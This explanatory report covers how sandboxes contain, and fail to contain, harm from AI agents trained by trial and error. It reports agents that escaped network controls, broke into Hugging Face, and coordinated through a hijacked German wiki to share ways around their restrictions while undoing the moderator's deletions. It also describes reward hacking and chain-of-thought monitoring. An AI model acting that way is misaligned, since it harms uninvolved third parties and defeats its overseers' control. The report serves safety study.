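# Accidental harms that a sandbox cannot contain when AI agents are trained by trial and error

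## What a training sandbox does, and what must still leave it

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. Most current agents use a large language model to choose ordinary computer actions, such as running commands, editing files, installing software and opening web pages. Developers improve these agents by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The agent attempts many tasks, each attempt is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

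An agent with a command line can make harmful mistakes, so developers let it practise in a sandbox, a container or virtual machine where its actions run, cut off from other systems except where the developers grant access. A broken sandbox can let harm out. Harm may also be possible when the sandbox works exactly as configured, and how much depends on what has to leave it for training to work.

### The training loop

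Training starts with a set of tasks. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for training coding agents, defines a task as a problem statement, a code repository in a prepared starting state, and a program that checks the result. The model reads the statement and writes a command, and the surrounding software executes it and returns the output. The model then writes the next command, and so on until the agent finishes or runs out of time. Each attempt, including all its actions and their results, is called a rollout.

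A grader then assigns the rollout a number, the reward. In LEGO-RL, the grader is the checking program, which returns 1 if the repository passes at the end and 0 if not. Graders can also be people, or models trained on people's preferences. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide based on the author's own training runs, describes learning from preferences as acquiring taste, and learning from a program such as a unit test as acquiring judgment.

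The last step changes the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, which sits in the weights (the adjustable numbers) of its model. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the basic form of the update. In present-day notation, for one rollout, it reads:

θ ← θ + α(R − b)∇log π(τ)

Here θ is the full set of weights, and the arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old one. The rollout is τ and its reward is R. The term π(τ) is the probability that the current policy produces the actions in that rollout, and ∇log π(τ) is the direction of change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. The learning rate α, a small positive number, sets the size of the step. The baseline b is roughly the reward an ordinary attempt would earn. The update makes a rollout's actions more likely if its reward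 is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

Suppose an agent attempts the same repair eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25, which can serve as b. The update then weights each success by +0.75 and each failure by −0.25. Du and colleagues use a variant that compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, and limits how far one update can shift the policy. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the agent learns nothing from them.

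The rule works because, as Williams proved, its average step never points against the gradient of expected reward. Expected reward is the sum, over all possible rollouts, of each rollout's probability times its reward. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of expected reward is the average of R∇log π(τ) over the rollouts the policy produces. Since probabilities add up to 1, ∇log π(τ) averages to zero, and subtracting a baseline from R leaves the average step unchanged. The computer's responses to the agent's commands do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient, and the agent can be trained without a model of the environment.

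This mathematics matters for accidents in two ways. First, one reward multiplies the gradient for the whole rollout, so every command in a successful attempt becomes more probable, including the careless ones. Second, the method depends on search, which Williams considered a necessary part of any reinforcement learning and obtained from randomness in the learner's output. An agent that learns this way will sometimes try an action whose result it does not yet know, and the harm from such a trial is an exploration hazard. In the older work on games and simulated control, as Verma remarks, the experimenter could freely reset the simulator. A sandbox restores this ability for agents that use real software. Algorithms can also make the learner more cautious, but *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to improve agents, still lists safe exploration among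 the open problems.

### What the sandbox isolates

A sandbox isolates the agent's files, processes and network traffic. The agent has its own filesystem and can see only the host folders that the builders share. It can start and stop programs inside the sandbox but cannot affect those outside. Its network traffic passes through a filter, which in a strict configuration blocks every destination the builders have not allowed.

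The strength of the barrier varies. A container is a set of processes that shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on. A microVM is a small virtual machine that boots its own kernel. According to the University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, a provisional guide for the university's own engineers, a flaw in the shared kernel can be enough to escape a container, while escaping a microVM first requires breaking virtualisation that the hardware enforces. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) describes a lighter design that replaces containers with a private directory and an isolated terminal session for each training task, and needs about 5% of the storage that containers do.

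When each rollout starts from a clean copy of the sandbox, damage done inside it does not carry over to the next rollout. Du and colleagues run every trial in a fresh sandbox. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes coding agents that receive a separate snapshot of the filesystem for each task, so that one run cannot contaminate another.

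Making a full clean copy for every sandbox would be wasteful. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a report on the sandbox platform of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a system that instead stacks read-only layers, one for the operating system, one for the task's code and others for tools, and puts a single writable layer on top. The agent sees one ordinary filesystem, but everything it changes is stored in the writable layer. One unit of the platform, with about 160 machines, serves some 3 million sandboxes on a typical day. The company makes an exception for very short tasks, which run in reusable containers with only a best-effort cleanup in between, so builders have to decide whether a fresh start is worth the extra resources.

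An agent asked to fix one failing test in a small project might try to clear some old build files, get the path wrong and delete the entire project. If the agent were working for a developer, the damage would depend on a sandbox setting. Docker, a maker of container software, sells sandboxes that can either mount the developer's folder directly, so that the agent edits the real files, or mount it read-only and give the agent a private clone. The deletion would destroy the developer's working files under the first setting and only the clone under the second.

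In training on a layered system like DeepSeek's, the deletion is recorded in the writable layer as markers that hide the files, while the read-only layer beneath still holds the whole project. The grader runs the tests, none pass, and it returns 0. If two of the other seven attempts succeeded, the deleting rollout is weighted by −0.25 in the update, and the mistaken command becomes a little less probable. The platform then discards the sandbox, and the next rollout begins with the project intact. The mistake has used up only part of the lifetime of one container, which at DeepSeek has a median of 17.4 minutes.

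The destructive attempt teaches the agent little about avoiding damage, however. An attempt that leaves the project intact but fails to find the bug earns the same 0 and enters the update with the same −0.25, because the reward depends only on whether the tests passed. The sandbox prevented lasting damage, so the training loop did not have to measure it.

### Perfect containment and containment failure

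Perfect containment is the assumption that nothing leaves the sandbox except through channels that its builders opened on purpose. A containment failure is any effect, even a harmless one, that leaves by another route, such as a forgotten connection. Harm done through an approved channel is not a containment failure, even if it is disastrous.

Real sandboxes do fail in this sense. In July 2026, during internal tests of their hacking ability, agents built on OpenAI's models got around the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the intrusion to July 11–13 and reports OpenAI's explanation that the actions were an unintended by-product of attempts to solve the tests. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a manager at the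 security firm Forescout, reports that in other incidents that year, configuration errors had left routes to the internet open while the models' instructions described a simulation. These incidents happened during evaluations, which measure a model without changing it, but training uses the same kind of sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it hardened its research environments, and that it now requires stronger isolation wherever model-written code runs.

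An agent can cause a containment failure without trying to escape. Huang and colleagues describe an ordinary text search over a whole filesystem that triggered a bug and crashed the kernel. They also describe a security exercise in which the agent ran the attack commands in its own container instead of sending them to the practice target, with a similar result. When several containers share a kernel, such a crash takes them all down. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, which adds a boundary around this kind of damage.

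The distinction is less clear when a channel is wider than its builders realised. Docker warns that some entries in its default list of permitted addresses cover many more services than the AI interfaces they are there for. Because the builders opened that route deliberately, traffic through it is compatible with perfect containment under the definition, even if the traffic surprises them. A route that exists because someone forgot to close it is a containment failure.

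Perfect containment is a generous assumption given the record of 2026, but it helps separate two kinds of problem. Better engineering can reduce the harm that follows from containment failures. Harm that is possible even under perfect containment needs some other remedy.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists encountered this distinction long before there were learning agents to contain. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. Operating systems of the time could already stop the service from reading files without permission. Lampson asked how to stop it from passing on data the customer had deliberately given it.

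Lampson began with total isolation, under which the confined program calls no other program. This would certainly prevent leaks, but he rejected it as "quite impractical" because it would forbid even asking the operating system to open a file, a request that can carry a signal. The program can make a file busy or free, and another program can read a message one bit at a time by testing the file at agreed moments. Lampson therefore allowed calls to programs the customer trusts, and sorted the remaining ways information could leak into three groups. Storage channels are files and other records that the confined program writes and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill, which its owner must see and in which the program can encode information. Covert channels are effects that nobody meant as communication, such as the load the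 program places on the machine.

In these terms an allowed channel is a legitimate channel, and the hidden channels belong with containment failure. Hidden channels are hard to remove altogether because, as Lampson noted, any effect on the system's performance, however small, can carry information. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert ones seemed to impose an unreasonable loss of performance. Modern sandboxes share machines far more densely. Huang and colleagues found that neighbouring work delayed a time-critical sandbox by 45.2% without protection and 17.3% with it. They were concerned with speed, but by Lampson's argument a measurable delay is also a possible signal, so no shared machine achieves perfect containment in the strict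 sense.

Lampson's remedy, masking, only partly works on the legitimate channels, which are the ones that matter for training. In masking, the customer rather than the service determines what goes into the channel. For example, the vendor publishes its prices and the customer computes the bill in advance, which leaves no room for a hidden message. A trainer can do something similar with the reward by having a separate program compute it and restricting it to 0 or 1. This can't be done with the rollout, because it consists of the agent's own choice of actions, and the trainer would learn nothing from it if those were fixed beforehand.

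Training violates another of Lampson's conditions, that a confined program must be memoryless, unable to keep information from one call to the next. The fresh sandbox meets this condition for files, but the purpose of the update rule is to carry information from one rollout into all later ones through the weights.

Lampson also noted that confinement does not prevent a service from failing to perform as advertised. He knew of no general technical solution short of certifying the program, but he thought the customer would at least have the incorrect outputs as evidence. That evidence is less reliable for agents. Huang and colleagues found agents reaching correct-looking results by collecting answers they were not meant to find, and concluded that checks on the final output cannot reliably establish whether an agent solved the task as intended.

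### Why some exits must stay open, and where harm can remain

A sandbox that let nothing out would be safe for the outside world but useless for training. The update rule needs the trajectory τ and the reward R from each rollout, and without them the policy would never change.

Current systems let out somewhat more than that minimum. At DeepSeek, the model runs on trusted servers outside the sandbox, and the network allows only one path between the servers and the sandbox. Each command goes in along that path and its output comes back, because the model needs the output to choose its next action. Even this necessary output can do damage. One agent started a command that prints without end, and the platform's record of the output, kept so that users could read it later, grew to tens of gigabytes.

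The new weights must also leave, because nobody could use the trained model if they stayed locked up. In LEGO-RL, the trainer sends them back to the servers that run the model, so that later rollouts come from the changed policy. After training, Du and colleagues published their models. DeepSeek has used its platform in training its models from V3.2 to V4.1.

Harm from a contained rollout can stay inside the sandbox or leave through an exit that somebody opened. Following the exits in the order training uses them gives five places where harm can remain, and the agent that deleted its project can appear in all five.

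During a rollout, the agent may be allowed to use outside channels for its task, such as web reading, a search tool or a package index. Huang and colleagues set these permissions for each task, and in their sample configuration a sandbox can reach the main Python package index but not the JavaScript one. If the repair task came with permission to write to the project's shared online repository, the agent could delete the project there too, and discarding the sandbox would not restore it. Hiding passwords from the agent would not prevent this. Docker's system attaches the owner's credentials to outgoing requests without showing them to the agent, which protects the credentials, but each request still carries the owner's authority.

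Some channels lead to people. A person may grade the rollouts, play the user in a practice conversation, or read transcripts to find out what went wrong, as researchers do in the final stage of Du and colleagues' workflow. Suppose the agent deletes the project and then assures a human tester that the files are safe. The tester now holds a false belief, which resetting the sandbox does not correct. This kind of harm happens as soon as the message arrives, whereas a message to another computer usually has to trigger something else before it causes harm.

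Rewards and records leave the sandbox when the rollout ends. If the grader counts failing tests and awards a 1 when it finds none, an agent that deletes the project's files earns full marks, because an empty project has no failing tests. This is reward hacking (earning reward in a way the task's designers did not intend), and the training update makes the deletion more probable. Du and colleagues write that the learning signal is only as trustworthy as the sandbox and the grader that produce it. Saved files can also carry problems into later training. DeepSeek lets agents build new training environments and save them as snapshots, and the platform removes leftover data before saving so that reference answers do not end up in other agents' tasks.

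The effects of all rollouts accumulate in the trained model. Because one reward covers every action in a rollout, when an agent clears directories recklessly but usually passes the tests, training reinforces the recklessness along with the repair. The habit does no harm in the sandbox, but when a user runs the finished model on a folder of real files, no read-only layer protects them.

An agent can still do damage inside the sandbox. If several agents share one, an agent can delete the others' work, which can be more than three hours' worth in the longest-lived one per cent of DeepSeek's containers. Normally this wastes only computing time. The loss would be greater if the sandbox held the only copy of something valuable, or anything that could itself be harmed.

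## Three views of what training needs besides isolation

Hardly anyone who trains agents would give up the sandbox, but people disagree about what to add to it. Some hold the isolation view, that a good sandbox needs little else because mistakes in a disposable copy do no harm. Others hold the reward view, that the reward matters most because the trained model leaves the sandbox with whatever habits the reward strengthened. A smaller group, mostly reinforcement learning theorists, holds the caution view, that the agent itself has to avoid dangerous trials. Few people hold any of these views in pure form, and some of the best arguments for one come from people who also accept another.

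### The isolation view

Verma says that an agent that can take real actions must never train on the live system. It must instead train on a sandboxed copy, on a mock back-end (a stand-in server with nothing real behind it) or in dry-run mode, in which the software goes through an action without carrying it out. Verma's example is a web agent that updates a customer's mailing address by operating a browser. Such an agent learns by trying large numbers of actions that nobody anticipated, so a trainer who connects it to a real delete button may "fire an irreversible action ten thousand times at 3 a.m."

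Verma applies the rule in stages. The model first imitates recorded attempts and then learns preferences from logs, without acting on anything in either step. Reinforcement learning takes place in the sandbox, and final tests run in dry-run mode. Only the finished product works on the live system, with limits on scope and rate, and a person must confirm its risky actions.

One view is that the agent should explore freely in the copy because of how the update rule works. The agent learns nothing when all eight attempts at a task fail, so progress on hard tasks depends on the occasional unusual attempt that works. An agent that avoids unfamiliar commands makes fewer of these attempts. That might be acceptable for the sake of safety outside a sandbox, but inside one, caution protects only a copy that the platform is about to discard, so on this view it slows learning for no benefit.

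Verma's book supports only half of this position. It requires replicas, but also a grader that checks for the requested result, including the right page, values and final state. If the grader checks only whether a form went through, the agent will learn to submit forms whether or not the result is right.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 brought calls for stricter sandboxes. In *What went wrong*, a CNN report from that month, Gold interviewed Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Ji pointed out that OpenAI's sandbox was not completely cut off and said companies should isolate test models more aggressively. That might mean flying engineers to a data centre to plug into the network there instead of running tests in the cloud. She also wanted companies to be able to cut a model's network access by hand.

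OpenAI announced tighter controls in August, but they failed a month later. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that on September 20 an agent working on an information-search task sent queries to a public chatbot, although it was not permitted to use the internet. The company acknowledged "a gap in our controls over network restrictions" and again paused training of its most advanced models. The July and September events were both containment failures, since the agents reached the internet by routes that OpenAI had not opened. METR (2026), a research organisation whose investigators spent six days at OpenAI, independently described the July event as a hack that agents coordinated over several days.

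Two such failures in three months at one of the best-funded developers show that perfect containment is an idealisation. They do not refute the isolation view, because its supporters can reply that the sandboxes were poorly built and better ones would have held. They are also weak evidence of how much harm would have remained if the sandboxes had held.

OpenAI later strengthened its isolation. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which it published in October 2026, describes an offline environment for training and evaluation, and attacks on its boundaries by the company's strongest models. According to *OpenAI addestra l'AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti*, an Italian news report from TecnoAndroid, training resumed on October 1. The agents now search an internal index, browse copies of web pages, use apps and post to an internal message board. Losing live browsing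 is a drawback, because it does a lot to develop an agent's abilities. Test agents explicitly instructed to break out of their virtual machines succeeded, and although OpenAI fixed several flaws, it does not claim to have removed the danger entirely.

### The boxed myopic agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives the most careful theoretical argument for isolation. It addresses the danger that a highly capable agent could gain power over people and take control of its own reward. The paper proposes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent designed to run inside a perfect box and to have no reason to seek that power or control.

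A computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a response and a reward between 0 and 1. The work comes in episodes of m steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step earns 0. When it is not exploring, the agent chooses its actions in episode i to maximise

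E[r(i,0) + r(i,1) + … + r(i,m−1)]

Here r(i,j) is the reward at step j of episode i, and E is the average the agent expects given everything it has observed. The agent is called myopic because the sum includes no rewards from later episodes. The agent cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then every reward in the episode is fixed. Its effects on the outside world, including any power it gains there, therefore cannot raise the sum.

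Cohen and colleagues found a gap in this argument. The agent maximises reward according to a learned model of the world, and that model could be wrong in a way that past data would never reveal. The reward might be the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two have always matched. An agent that learned to maximise the stored number could have a reason to trick the operator into starting, after leaving the room, some process that changes that number.

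They fix this by favouring models that need little memory. Each candidate model starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the amount of memory the model uses to predict events within an episode. A model that tracks the outside world while the episode runs should need more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens. They prove that, as β shrinks towards 0, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that any accurate but harmful model needs more memory than the true one. Their evidence for this assumption is indirect. Among agents that scored above the median on a public leaderboard, memory use grew with the size of the environment.

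Nobody could run BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. The safety result also holds only in the limit, so it doesn't guarantee safety in early episodes.

BoMAI also departs from the isolation view by not letting the agent explore freely, even inside a perfect box. A human mentor chooses the actions in exploratory episodes. The agent hands over to the mentor with probability min(1, η × IG), where IG is the information it expects to gain from the episode and η is a constant. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and this probability falls towards 0.

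The argument has a further limit for accidents. It concerns incentives, so it covers changes the agent would make to the outside world to increase its reward, but not effects that bring it no reward. For example, the operator eventually leaves the room and may act on what the agent wrote. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. They consider this failure tolerable because people could find the faults and adjust the system, as they do with current systems. But an operator who had already acted on bad advice would find the fault too late.

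Ordinary agent training resembles the episodic half of BoMAI because the basic update credits the actions in a rollout only with that rollout's reward. It lacks the boxed half whenever a task includes a live channel to the outside. The agent can then change something there before its reward is decided, such as a web page that the grader will consult.

### The reward view

Sealing a sandbox doesn't stop training from reinforcing careless successes, and a better seal leaves less damage for a grader to notice. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Gold that AI models consider the consequences of their actions only if somebody trains them to. He compared them to a person who must find $10 million by the end of the day. Breaking into a bank vault would meet that goal, even if it led to an arrest later. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the break-in supports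 this view. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing outside their task and that such probing became more common.

OpenAI's plan after the break-in combines hardened security, monitoring, alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and a faster response to incidents. In a companion post, OpenAI pairs more isolated sandboxes with stricter alignment requirements throughout a model's life. The alignment work starts before reinforcement learning, with training data about destructive actions and unauthorised access. During reinforcement learning, the company is adding alignment reward models, which identify and discourage unsafe behaviour, and more training data on situations in which agents could harm third parties. It is also setting severity thresholds at which staff must contain a problem immediately, correct it during training, or fix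 it before the next run. It says it is also expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping.

This example shows what a second score could do. An agent attempts a repair eight times. One attempt succeeds carefully, one succeeds but also wipes files it should have left alone, one fails and wipes files, and the other five fail harmlessly. If the reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing them, the average is 0.25. If the grader also subtracts 1 for wiping files, the rewards become 1, 0, −1 and five zeros, and the average is 0. The table gives each attempt's weight in the update.

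| Attempt | Weight with tests only | Weight with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful success | +0.75 | +1 |
| Success that wipes files | +0.75 | 0 |
| Failure that wipes files | −0.25 | −1 |
| Each harmless failure | −0.25 | 0 |

With the penalty, the update no longer reinforces the careless success, and it distinguishes a destructive failure from a harmless one. Both effects require a grader that detects the missing files, and a grader can penalize only damage that somebody thought to check for.

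Tasks need as much attention as graders. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test behind the July break-in. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Agents that kept working on problems they could not solve were the most likely to go beyond what they were allowed to do. These figures come from an evaluation, but OpenAI acknowledges that it also struggles to ensure that every training problem can be solved in the intended way, given the scale of its training runs.

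Verma gives similar advice for smaller projects and recommends preference tuning before reinforcement learning, because training on task success alone will teach an agent to break a safety rule if doing so raises its completion rate by a few points. The preferences come from a checker that passes or fails each step. Verma compares a passing and a failing step from the same page, rather than whole rollouts. Most failed rollouts are largely correct except for one bad step, and in a measurement that Verma cites, blaming the whole rollout lowered the success rate by about 6.5%. Comparing steps also avoids the weakness of a single reward for the whole rollout.

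OpenAI's plan also relies heavily on monitoring. The company is extending its checks on models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

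Critics of the plan object that monitoring can stop a bad action but doesn't change the model that attempted it. OpenAI's own preliminary experiments give this objection some support. The instructions and software that the company uses for its coding product cut agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of the baseline. These did not change the weights, so the tendency presumably remained there and could return under other instructions. Still, stopping an attack has value whatever its cause, and trainers can penalise the bad rollouts that a monitor flags.

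Outsiders have had few ways to check what a company's training rewards. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research, another assessor, will publish a report on training incentives that tests the claim that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will have less than the employee-level access pledged by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

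### The caution view

The case for cautious agents is that a learner has to explore, cannot know in advance which unfamiliar actions are dangerous, and cannot undo every mistake. Cohen and colleagues note in the BoMAI paper that Dario Amodei and others discussed this problem in 2016 for agents that work under limited human oversight in environments that are not ergodic. In an ergodic environment, an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes this, and engineers can make the assumption true by using a resettable sandbox.

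*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives the strongest formal result without the assumption. It considers computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a computer could calculate to any precision, and does not assume that the environment ever restarts. An agent's value V is its expected future reward, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled so that the highest possible value is 1. V* is the value of the best policy from the agent's present position. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V* − V shrinks to 0 with probability 1 in every computable environment.

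This standard is lenient because V* is calculated from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal if nobody could do better from inside the trap. The theorem also relies on the No Heaven assumption, which says that no course of action in the real environment has a value that approaches 1, meaning the agent cannot secure near-maximal reward forever.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, any event E will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. E is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed sequence of k actions would cause E with probability above some ε > 0. When E is the agent's own destruction, the theorem implies that the agent ends up either destroyed or permanently unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent in the real world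 could hardly lose every means of destroying itself without losing most of its other abilities.

The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every course of action in every situation that recurs. Suppose it tries one n times in a recurring situation and then never again. A second world could match the real one except that the next try would bring maximal reward forever. This world is computable, so the agent's guarantee covers it, and everything the agent has seen fits both worlds. In the second world, the agent could get a value of 1 by trying again, but it never does. Under the No Heaven assumption, its actual value stays below 1, so the gap between the two values never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.

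If each try at a destructive action has at least a probability ε of causing destruction, the chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)^n, which approaches 0 as n grows. With ε at 1%, the bound is about 37% after 100 tries and less than 1% after 500. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out safely.

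The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee, but one of the paper's examples shows what such an agent can miss. At each step the agent can take a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5, or an uncertain one that gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. It starts with probability 1/2 that the uncertain action will never give a reward and 1/4 that it does so from the beginning, with the rest spread over later times. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. One early try is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is more than 0.5. If a try at step 100 fails, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. The agent therefore stops trying, and if the rewards start at step 150, it will never find out.

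The theorem does not show that a coding agent in training will wreck anything. It concerns infinite time and agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance, and nobody offers such a guarantee for a language model. A sealed sandbox also makes the result much less worrying. Cohen and colleagues remark that "incapacitated" is the wrong word for a chess program that cannot destroy itself, and an agent that starts every rollout with an intact copy of its environment is in much the same position. It can try everything without lasting loss, as the isolation view claims.

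With an open channel, however, E can be any event, including the deletion of a shared online repository, and a learner that kept trying everything would eventually cause it. Scale alone can have a similar effect. One unit of DeepSeek's platform serves about 3 million sandboxes a day, so an accident with a one-in-a-million chance in each would happen about three times a day.

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores on its own. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let a mentor choose the next action. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring goes to 0. This is a weaker guarantee than optimality. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both its mentor and earlier agents with the optimality guarantee,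 but this was a small test of an idealised design.

The mentor need not be an expert, but the trainers must trust the mentor to avoid the harm in question. Cohen and colleagues agree that a supervisor who could recognise every risky action would do better to block those actions and let the agent explore otherwise. But they doubt that people can recognise every risky action in complex environments, where a mentor may avoid danger only because the dangerous sequences of actions are complicated and unfamiliar.

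### Where the views divide

The isolation view depends heavily on whether builders can close the live channels. OpenAI's offline world shows that copies can replace a good deal of searching, reading and posting, with some loss of ability. Cappos told Gold that companies have a strong incentive to do without security controls unless their competitors adopt them too, which makes that loss harder to accept. Komaitis (2026), in *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's 'Rogue' Agent Isn't Alignment*, called reduced internet access for agents the wrong lesson to draw from what happened in July. He would rather have ways to establish whether an agent is acting within the authority it was given. He was writing about agents in general, so a trainer could agree with him and still use copies for practice. But resetting the sandbox does not undo what agents write to the live web, and OpenAI acknowledged that some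 of its agents had written to it, in a case reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

Trainers would also have to find substitutes for people. BoMAI's sealed room includes an operator because no known program can score some tasks, such as constructing a good argument or proposing a research agenda. Cohen and colleagues state that the operator is not a safety measure. Simulated users and automated graders can do some of this work, but where they cannot, somebody has to read what the agent writes while it is still learning.

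The reward view depends on whether models keep the habits they learn in training. If a model stopped deleting things carelessly once it left training, or if later training reliably removed the habit, a sealed sandbox might be enough. If the habit persists, a more secure sandbox leaves an important source of harm in place. OpenAI's result with its product instructions is consistent with either possibility, because the same kind of model behaved very differently under different instructions.

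The caution view depends on methods that work on real agents without impairing learning too much. Mentee relies on a mentor who already avoids the harm, and such a mentor may not exist for a task that nobody has done before. Other methods need a measure of the harm, which the trainer has to supply inside a sealed copy. Constrained optimisation, for example, limits that measure while the agent pursues reward.

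## Harm done through network access that was allowed

A developer who wants agents to practise searching can let them read the live web but not write to it. Unlike reading a book, reading a web page can change something, because the agent has to send a request to somebody else's computer, and the program there determines what the request does.

### How reading a page can change a website

HTTP, the system of messages that browsers and web servers exchange, gives every request a method. The two most common are GET, which asks for a page, and POST, which submits something such as a completed form. The current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), classes GET as a safe method, meaning that the sender asks only to read and does not expect the server to change anything. Programs that build search indexes or load pages in advance to save time depend on this rule,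 since they request huge numbers of pages that no person has looked at first.

A sandbox's network filter can also rely on the HTTP convention that GET requests only read data, by allowing them and blocking POST requests. But the filter can check only the request's method, while the website's code determines what the request does. Nothing in HTTP prevents a programmer from building a site that deletes a record whenever it receives a GET request for a particular address. Fielding and colleagues hold the site's owner responsible for such a design, and not the sender, which did not ask for the change. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it does not restore the deleted record.

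Google ran into this problem in May 2005, when it released Web Accelerator, a free program that made browsing feel faster by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked on them. The program sent only the kind of request that the HTTP standard calls safe, but in some web applications "delete" was an ordinary link. Users of Backpack, an online organiser from 37signals, lost pages because the accelerator followed those links. Confirmation pop-ups did not prevent this, since the accelerator requested the address directly and never displayed them.

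The accelerator caused harm partly because of bad site design and partly because its user had already logged in, so the server treated its requests as the user's own. The login page would have stopped a search engine's crawler following the same links. Trainers can therefore remove much of the danger by giving agents no accounts or passwords. This does not help with sites that let strangers make changes, such as public wikis.

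Even a well-built site changes a little with every visit. Fielding and colleagues note that servers usually log each request, that a full log can make the server fail, and that following an advertisement can charge the advertiser's account. They still count such requests as safe, because the reader did not ask for those effects. Each request also uses some of the server's capacity. It sends information out of the sandbox too, because the agent chooses which page to request and the server's owner can see that choice. In Lampson's terms, web reading is a legitimate channel, and the confined program controls what is sent through it.

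### The German wiki

In May and June 2026, AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language wiki about programming that anyone can edit. SiliconANGLE reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

The agents were working on timed tasks that required them to find information on the web. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), OpenAI intended their environment to allow reading on the internet but not writing. The technology site tbreak reports that the agents first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on May 11 and first succeeded on May 24. Programmer Simon Willison writes on his weblog that they began by posting lists of links, and that a human moderator noticed the pages on June 2 and cleaned them up. Activity rose sharply on June 16, and over the following week the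 agents made about 13,000 edits on a site that usually received about two a year.

By then the agents were using the wiki to exchange answers, discuss technical problems and share ways around their restrictions. The site was edited by volunteers, and its moderator, who had never agreed to take part in AI research, kept deleting pages. On June 19 some agents noticed the deletions and began keeping backup copies and replacing what had been removed. Editing stopped on June 22, apart from a last burst on July 1 and 2.

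The moderator had been dealing with the effects since early June, so when The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states that nobody noticed until late August, that is true only of the cause. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, worked out the cause. Reuters reports that two of them, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, came across the edits while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent behaviour. The group attributed roughly 17,000 edits on DseWiki to agents, and about 18,000 posts across all the sites it examined. The figure of 15,000 comes from the first Reuters report.

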